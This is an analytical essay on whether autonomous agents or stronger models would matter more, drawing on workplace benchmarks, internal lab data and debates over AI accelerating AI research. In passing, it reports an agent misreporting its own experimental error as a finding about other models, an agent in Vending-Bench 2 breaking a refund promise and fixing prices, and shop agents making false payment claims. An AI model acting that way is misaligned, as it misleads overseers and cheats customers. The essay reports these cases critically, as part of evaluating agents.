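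Notes and retrieval count as continual learning if the term refers to the result, but not if it refers to the mechanism. If an agent's notes make its hundredth report better than its first, the customer gets what an employer wants from experience, even though the network has not changed. Patel objects that text can't hold enough information. He thinks summaries will work fairly well in programming, where most of the relevant information is already text, but fail in jobs that rely on unspoken experience.

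### Do agents get better with practice?

To test for this, researchers would need more than a rising success rate, because later tasks might simply be easier. A good experiment would give an agent a long series of different tasks in the same workplace, and give each late task to a fresh copy of the agent as well. The benefit of experience on task k would then be

gain(k) = success with experience − success of the fresh copy,

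with both agents allowed the same amount of computation. If the gain kept growing with k, the agent would be learning the job. If it levelled off after a few tasks, the agent might only have learned where the files were.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that agents that stored what they learned from fixing a mistake did better when given the same task again. Repeating the same task does not test whether agents can apply a lesson to a slightly different case, as an employee is expected to do.

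The simple notes in Khanal and colleagues' test did more harm than good, but they had only one task in which to justify the effort of keeping them, whereas a manual written by an employee may justify the time spent on it only over the following year. In the Fermat project, the shared map helped the agents keep track of what they had done, but that doesn't show that they became better mathematicians.

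Together, these results show that written memory can preserve particular facts and fixes. They don't establish whether an agent can build up the general competence that made METR's own programmers so much faster than its contractors.

### Does continual learning need a new method?

Patel argued for a new method in a December 2025 essay, which Vasco Grilo later reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories were spending heavily to train models on particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, because an agent could pick up the spreadsheet at work. If models were not about to learn that way, he argued, human-level AI was not close. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told him the month before that models "generalize dramatically worse than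 people". A person learns to drive in tens of hours, and it is not obvious that more reinforcement learning will produce anything comparable.

The dilemma is weaker than it seems. A laboratory might train a model to use spreadsheets because this makes it useful now, even if the laboratory expects to have a model that learns better in a few years. Training on many kinds of software could itself make a model better at learning unfamiliar software.

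Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objects to the comparison with employees. He sees no reason why AI systems should have to learn the way people do, and thinks models with more context and better ways of using it could get the same benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, describes an advantage AI has over people. Once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he writes, "that's it, it's done". A company loses an employee's skill when that person leaves, but it can keep a working set of instructions and copy it to a thousand agents overnight.

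The reply is strongest for work whose instructions can be written down. It doesn't help with Patel's transcripts, because he could recognise a good edit but couldn't explain to the model how to make one. Longer contexts may help, since a model could read hundreds of his past corrections instead of a summary. Patel expects gradual progress. He compares continual learning to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and developers have kept improving since. Learning from examples in a prompt came from scaling, so his comparison supports the models-first view more than his dilemma does.

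### What people predicted for 2026

Jakub Pachocki's forecast of intern-level research by September 2026 was roughly right for well-specified work. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without help, and few employers would expect an intern to do that. But a good intern also becomes more useful over the summer, and there is little evidence that agents improve in this way.

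Only one year of Karpathy's decade has passed, which is hardly enough to refute his forecast. But he did underestimate how soon coding agents would become useful. They had been little help to him in writing nanochat, a small chatbot program with an unusual design, because they kept defaulting to common ways of writing code. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the month after the interview, and within a year Willison could get an agent to build any software he could clearly describe, though he still had to provide the description.

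Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He had earlier put that milestone at 2032 in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. The clearest gains of 2026 came from improved written records, such as the Fermat map and the stored repairs. These gains fit both Patel's expectation of gradual progress and Lambert's view that agents can retain a good deal without learning as people do.

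## How agents perform on real work

Employers care about judgment and memory mainly because finishing a job requires them. Several organisations have therefore given agents whole jobs, from freelance design projects to running a shop, and checked whether the results were good enough to use. Agents do much worse on these tests than expected from their time horizons, although they are improving quickly.

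### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an agent could replace a freelancer. It consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human Progress' *a significant increase in digital labor automation* explains that human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for work that falls just short.

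The best agent at launch automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. The later figures below come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About 21% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | About 21% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

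This is a very large improvement for 13 months, but the best model still falls short of a professional on most projects. The results are also lower than the length of the work would suggest. Mazeika and colleagues report that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. If success fell with task length as gradually as it did for GPT-5, an agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly what The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra, would complete about 73 per cent of 11.5-hour tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 21 per cent of the freelance projects. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of work, since METR's tasks are mostly software and the index includes a lot of drawing, modelling and sound.

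In the original test, 45.6 per cent of the agents' failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete work. Some later failures are harder to spot. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model had no textures and was badly misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

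The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to save money on evaluators. This agent opened both sets of files in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether to accept the AI's work. The organisation calibrated it on earlier models but concluded that human judges were still necessary. Without a reliable automated judge, laboratories also lack a cheap reward signal for training agents on such projects.

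The rise in the automation rate only partly supports the models-first view. According to Human Progress, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, including Claude Fable 5, that it had also paired with stronger scaffolds, so better software around the models may account for some of the gain. The difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to scaffolds, since both models come from Anthropic and the company reported their scores together.

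### Office tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index, has tested whether AI can do its employees' jobs. In February 2026, Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to hand his work over to AI, which failed every task. He forecast that by the end of the decade, AI would no longer fail them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test that followed in October.

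In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test of six models on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch marked the work against the requirements it sets for its staff, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

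Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues warn that this score does not mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

An agent can meet most of the requirements in a set of tasks and still finish none of the tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 65 per cent chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all ten only about 1 per cent of the time. To do so half the time, it would need a 93 per cent chance on each. Real requirements are not independent, but the example suggests that the number of tasks an agent can take over may stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

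The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. One task was to make a chart in Epoch's house style, based on many examples. Claude Fable 5.1's chart had so much information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its experiment.

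The second mistake is more worrying for anyone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised. Anyone who opens a cluttered chart can see the problem, but a reader of the pilot's results would have to check how GPT-6 Astra set up the experiment to discover that the finding was false.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Yet Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 had also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing before its release. The earlier project had taken 11 days. A model can therefore formalise a very long proof, with software checking every step, and still fall short on an ordinary week's work at a small research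 organisation.

This is a small test that reflects one employer's tastes. Judging models on a single attempt is also harsh, since a new employee would normally get comments on a draft. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score will understate how much of its work AI has taken over.

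### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has far more data, because its researchers use agents all day. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task staff had given to coding agents would take a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

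Success rates generally rose between January and July, but the agents still needed a lot of guidance. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a small correction or a rescue, so the agents might have completed some of these tasks alone.

In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which used a revised method and included success rates without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

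| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March 2026 | Success without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in the shorter band and nearly tripled in the longer one. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents. Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, which would make progress look faster than it was. They may also have delegated harder tasks, which would make it look slower. For example, if an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of difficult ones, its overall success rate falls from 68 to 44 per cent when the share of difficult tasks rises from a fifth to three fifths.

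The two reports together show how much agents' success depends on having a person available. If people were still intervening in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, then agents completed more than 70 per cent of all tasks of that length with or without help, compared with 35 per cent alone. The change in method makes this only a rough illustration. Still, an agent that can't finish a day-long task alone may be very useful to someone who checks on it twice.

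OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most day-long tasks without human help.

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Code is easier to check than most work, so the difference between verifiable tasks and judgment tasks does not alone explain this gap. The coding tasks may have been longer, or the code may have had to work within a large existing system that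 is hard to test in isolation.

OpenAI's staff now ask each other for less technical help. OpenAI reports that researchers posted less in one of the main internal support channels, apparently without moving to another. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But very little of what the agents wrote was still high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

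People are also supervising more agents at once. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at a time. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. The Rundown AI points out that running time measures activity and is a poor guide to the quality of the results.

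### Running a small business

Freelance projects and research tasks end within days, but a business has no natural end, and a bad decision can keep costing money for months. In early 2025, the AI safety company Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Each step is simple, but the agent has to keep the business going through thousands of them.

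In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders and then drifted into long, irrelevant exchanges. In one run, an agent decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Failures did not tend to begin when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was not the main cause.

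A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a year of business and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached an average balance of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, released three months earlier. It made some of this money dishonestly, for example by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay. In a version with several competing agents, it also arranged to fix prices. Because the score is based on profit, this behavior counts as success, although an honest business could not leave such an agent unsupervised.

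In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent manage a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and people stocked the shelves for it. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person.

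The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Newer models ran the shop, and Claudius had better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. The shop expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, but this helped less than making Claudius follow set procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic's staff could still talk Claudius into bad deals and often had to step in.

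Both the models and the scaffold changed between the two phases of Project Vend, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The value of simple procedures still supports the agents-first view, because it came from how Anthropic organised the work. These trials also used models from before autumn 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Newer models can keep playing through a long game. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 17 per cent, compared with an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. But the game has fixed rules and no customers asking for discounts, so winning it is weak evidence that an agent could run a shop.

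### The gap between benchmarks and workplaces

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how far benchmark-based horizons exceed what agents can do at work. He derived the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index. At 80 per cent success, they are 33 times the horizon he calculates for work inside OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. The original *AI 2027* forecast, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

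He also estimates that the leading models had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the first figure if we apply the curve METR fits to its results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

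1. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length of a two-to-four-hour task and 5.7 hours as that of a four-to-eight-hour task. These are the geometric means of each band's limits.
2. The curve passes through October's success rates of 46 and 35 per cent if k is about 0.66 and h, the 50 per cent horizon, is about 2.2 hours.
3. With those values, success reaches 80 per cent at a task length of about 16 minutes.

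This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so he is right that the internal 80 per cent horizon is minutes long. Repeating the calculation with the March figures shows how the horizon has changed.

| Month | 50% horizon inside OpenAI | 80% horizon inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The table is consistent with slow growth at 80 per cent, but both figures in that column lie far below the shortest task in the data. October's 80 per cent horizon would have been 9 minutes if the success rate on the shorter tasks had been 44 per cent instead of 46, and 26 minutes if it had been 48 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon is steadier. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling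 about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's measure.

Benchmark results make the ratio of 33 more plausible than the ratio of 133. METR has usually found 80 per cent horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, so GPT-6 Astra's reported 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80 per cent horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. If the internal figure is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 6.6 hours, close to that range. A ratio of 133 implies about 26.7 hours, which would require a 50 per cent horizon of more than 100 hours.

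### How much the objections explain

Critics of Naam's comparison have questioned his use of Epoch's index. A model that is unusually good at mathematics, such as GPT-6 Astra, can get a high overall score without being equally good at the software work that METR tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 on the overall index at release, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. The two-point gap between the overall and software scores equals less than two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, using the overall score instead of the software score would inflate the horizon estimate by a factor of only about 1.4.

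Impossible tasks could matter more. A researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work, or to analyse a file that no longer exists. Such tasks count as failures even though nobody could complete them. METR's tasks seldom have this problem, because a person has completed most of them. If a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, which is only a guess, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 57.5 and 43.75 per cent. The same calculation would then give an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16.

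The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours. This would explain more of the gap than either the choice of index or impossible tasks. Multiplying all three factors gives a range of about 19 to 68, which includes Naam's ratio of 33.

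These estimates are rough, and the true factors may be smaller, but they show that METR's chart and OpenAI's figures can both be accurate. If both are, Naam is right that people should not expect a horizon of several hours to hold for their own work, but he goes too far in claiming that the charts are wrong.

The effect of which tasks researchers delegate is harder to estimate. They may keep easy jobs that take less time to do than to describe, which would make the agents' tasks harder on average, but they may also keep the work that requires the most judgment, which would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's count of unaided successes also depends on when people step in. If an impatient researcher takes over a task the agent would have finished, the agent's measured success rate falls.

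Anthropic has not published comparable data, so its models may do much better at work. Naam calls the company's secrecy irresponsible. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The estimate is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's 46 per cent, because it is a share of all the company's research work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's figure is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate. Outside tests don't establish whether Anthropic's models are better either. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, only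 tied with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's office tasks.

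## The arguments over which would change more

Agents still need help with most of the real jobs that companies and researchers have given them, so the dispute is partly about what would happen if they no longer needed it. Each side's argument depends on a series of premises, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

### The case for agents

The argument has four steps:

1. Human supervision limits what language models are worth, because a model can produce work faster than people can request, read and correct it.
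2. Without supervision, the supply of labour would grow with computing power. A company could double its workforce by running twice as many agents.
3. That labour would include AI research.
4. Better AI would then do better AI research, so progress would feed itself.

If all four are true, agents would change more than an ordinary improvement in models, because they would affect how fast everything else improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adds that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

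### Is supervision really the limit?

Spending inside OpenAI is some evidence that the need to find and oversee work for agents limits how much many people use them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. The spread is suggestive because these people work for the same company, but their jobs also differ, and spending more on agents does not necessarily mean getting more done.

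Critics of the premise say that the real limit is ability. People supervise agents because agents make mistakes, and sending the supervisor home would not correct any of them. Suppose checking an agent's work takes a fraction c of the time needed to do it by hand, the agent succeeds with probability q, and a person redoes every failure. The human time per task, as a fraction of doing it by hand, is

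c + (1 − q),

so delegation saves time only if q is greater than c. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October. If checking takes half as long as the work, each task costs 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04 times the original effort, and the researcher would have done better alone. If checking takes a tenth as long, the figure is 0.64. This is too harsh on the agents, because a small correction is often enough to rescue a failed attempt.

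Supporters can accept all this and define a truly autonomous agent as one that is right often enough to be left alone. That definition keeps their premise true, but the premise no longer favours agents over stronger models, because the extra reliability could come from either. In some uses supervision also adds no work, as when someone asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis and wants to read the answer anyway.

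### Labour that grows with computing power

Hiring a researcher takes months, but a company with the chips can start another agent in seconds. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures what OpenAI calls "agent-workdays of effort", rather than the three days of research output that Kahn describes.

The main obstacle is the work that agents can't do. If agents do a share a of a project, and do it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

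1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a project would take people ten weeks and agents do 80 per cent of it ten times faster, the agents' part shrinks from eight weeks to 0.8. The people's part still takes two weeks, so the project takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. If people then spend half as long checking the agents' part as they would have spent doing it, checking adds four weeks, and the project takes 6.8 weeks, about 1.5 times faster than before.

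| Situation | Length of the ten-week project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do 80%, ten times faster, with no checking | 2.8 weeks | 3.6 |
| The same, but checking takes half the original time | 6.8 weeks | 1.5 |
| Agents a hundred times faster, checking takes half the original time | 6.1 weeks | 1.6 |
| Agents ten times faster, checking takes a tenth of the original time | 3.6 weeks | 2.8 |

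Faster agents hardly help once checking takes up most of the time, while easier checking nearly doubles the gain. Running many projects at once doesn't remove the limit either, so labour does not grow with computing power in this case. With half-time checking, each project still needs six weeks of human work, so a person can complete at most 1.7 times as many projects as before, however many agents the company runs.

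The same formula also gives the best argument for treating full autonomy as a different kind of change. Even if agents worked instantly and needed no checking, a project could go at most 5 times faster if humans still did 20 per cent of the work. The limit would be 20 times if they did 5 per cent, and 100 times if they did 1 per cent. Handing over the last few per cent of a project therefore speeds it up far more than handing over the first few. People can also reorganise a project around its bottlenecks, for instance by asking for work in a form that software can check.

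Past that point, chips and electricity become the limit. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres used about 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, and a government laboratory expects 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. The four largest cloud companies are on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. An agent workforce could grow quickly, but only with more spending on chips and electricity.

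### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Experts disagree about what it means that AI companies use AI in their research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about the subject. Some observers think full automation is on its way, while others regard AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers have always used.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They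 would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. This may be why Epoch AI's index, which relies on public results, showed no second break in the trend up to June.

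METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work and is willing to publish criticism, which makes it more credible, but readers still have to trust its judgment.

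Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes an August report in which the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

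A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from the public version of the assessment, which she had no part in writing:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. This follows if methods previously supplied between half and two thirds of the growth. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
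2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Her result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Their reports are weak confirmation, since METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted even a fourfold gain from an earlier model. It took "4x" to mean that the AI would be as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast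 without it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. He uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Making progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if research compute is unchanged, but only about 3 times as much if compute doubles. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half in the second case. Roughly, if labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would deserve 55 per cent of the credit, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent. Anthropic could afford the chips, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* However, if the company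 bought them because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, AI also deserves part of the credit for the extra compute.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some components while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and reports that AI wrote most of the production code but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

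The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker form of self-improvement than a system doing that work alone. AI could give useful help with many parts of the work without measurably shortening the whole, as the bottleneck formula predicts. The situation may also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have described AI's contribution more generously than the safety report did.

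AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though it is unclear by how much. The evidence for this is weaker support for the case for agents in particular. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if progress at Anthropic has doubled, people were still directing the work. In its May review, METR had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before full automation. If acceleration happens this way, it does not require removing human supervision.

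### Would progress feed itself?

One speed-up does not automatically lead to another. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research labour available, but each doubling also takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, how long the next one takes depends on how labour combines with computing power.

| What limits research | Effect of doubling labour on the pace | Length of successive doublings |
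|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2 times | 12, 9 and 6.8 months |
| Labour and fixed compute, in Tadepalli's formula | 1.46 times | 12, 12.3 and 12.6 months |
| Compute only | None | 12, 18 and 27 months |

Progress keeps accelerating in the first row and becomes very slow in the last. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about how good agents are can still disagree completely about the consequences. Tom's Hardware describes this disagreement between Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and Epoch AI. Davidson thinks there is a chance that a shortage of computing power would not slow accelerating progress until its late stages. Epoch AI answers that if labour and computing power each depend on the other, progress from better software alone will stall.

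*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But OpenAI does not expect its overall pace to increase as fast as its code output and number of experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

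One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to show which row of the table is closest to the truth. The case that agents would be the bigger shift is weakest at this last step, and most of its more dramatic conclusions depend on that step.

### The case for stronger models

The opposing argument is about breadth:

1. A stronger model improves every use at once, from chatbots and translation to medical advice, and agents too.
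2. The cost of a given ability falls quickly, so the improvement soon reaches everyone.
3. Some of the hardest intellectual work needs only a strong enough model and a short request.

Models have improved very unevenly, and their judgment has lagged behind their performance on work that can be checked. A better score in mathematics may do little for someone who wants advice about a difficult colleague. But the case for scaling doesn't require equal gains, because a new model replaces the old one in millions of conversations on the day of its release, whereas a company that wants to use agents has to rearrange its work first.

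Partial help with all work can raise output as much as full automation of some of it. If better models save everyone 20 per cent of their working time, each person can do 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much. If agents take over 20 per cent of all work completely, the gain is the same. But the share of work that agents take over could keep rising, which would raise the ceiling in the bottleneck formula, whereas assistance always leaves a person with something to do on each task.

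Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster than that average. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

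Cheaper answers save little when a person has to read them. If a professional who earns $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on an answer, her time costs $20, so it makes little difference whether the answer cost 30 cents or nothing. The savings are large for long agent runs. If costs fall 13-fold per year, work that now costs one of OpenAI's heaviest users $7,000 a day would cost about $540 a day after one year, less than the median researcher spends now. Better models and software cause the fall in costs, but agents may benefit from it most.

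### What a single prompt can hide

Mathematics is the best test of whether a strong model alone can do hard work. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day, all of which shared a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them.

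At first sight this strongly favours the models-first view. Someone sent the model a question and it returned new mathematics, without weeks of guidance or a virtual research department built for each problem.

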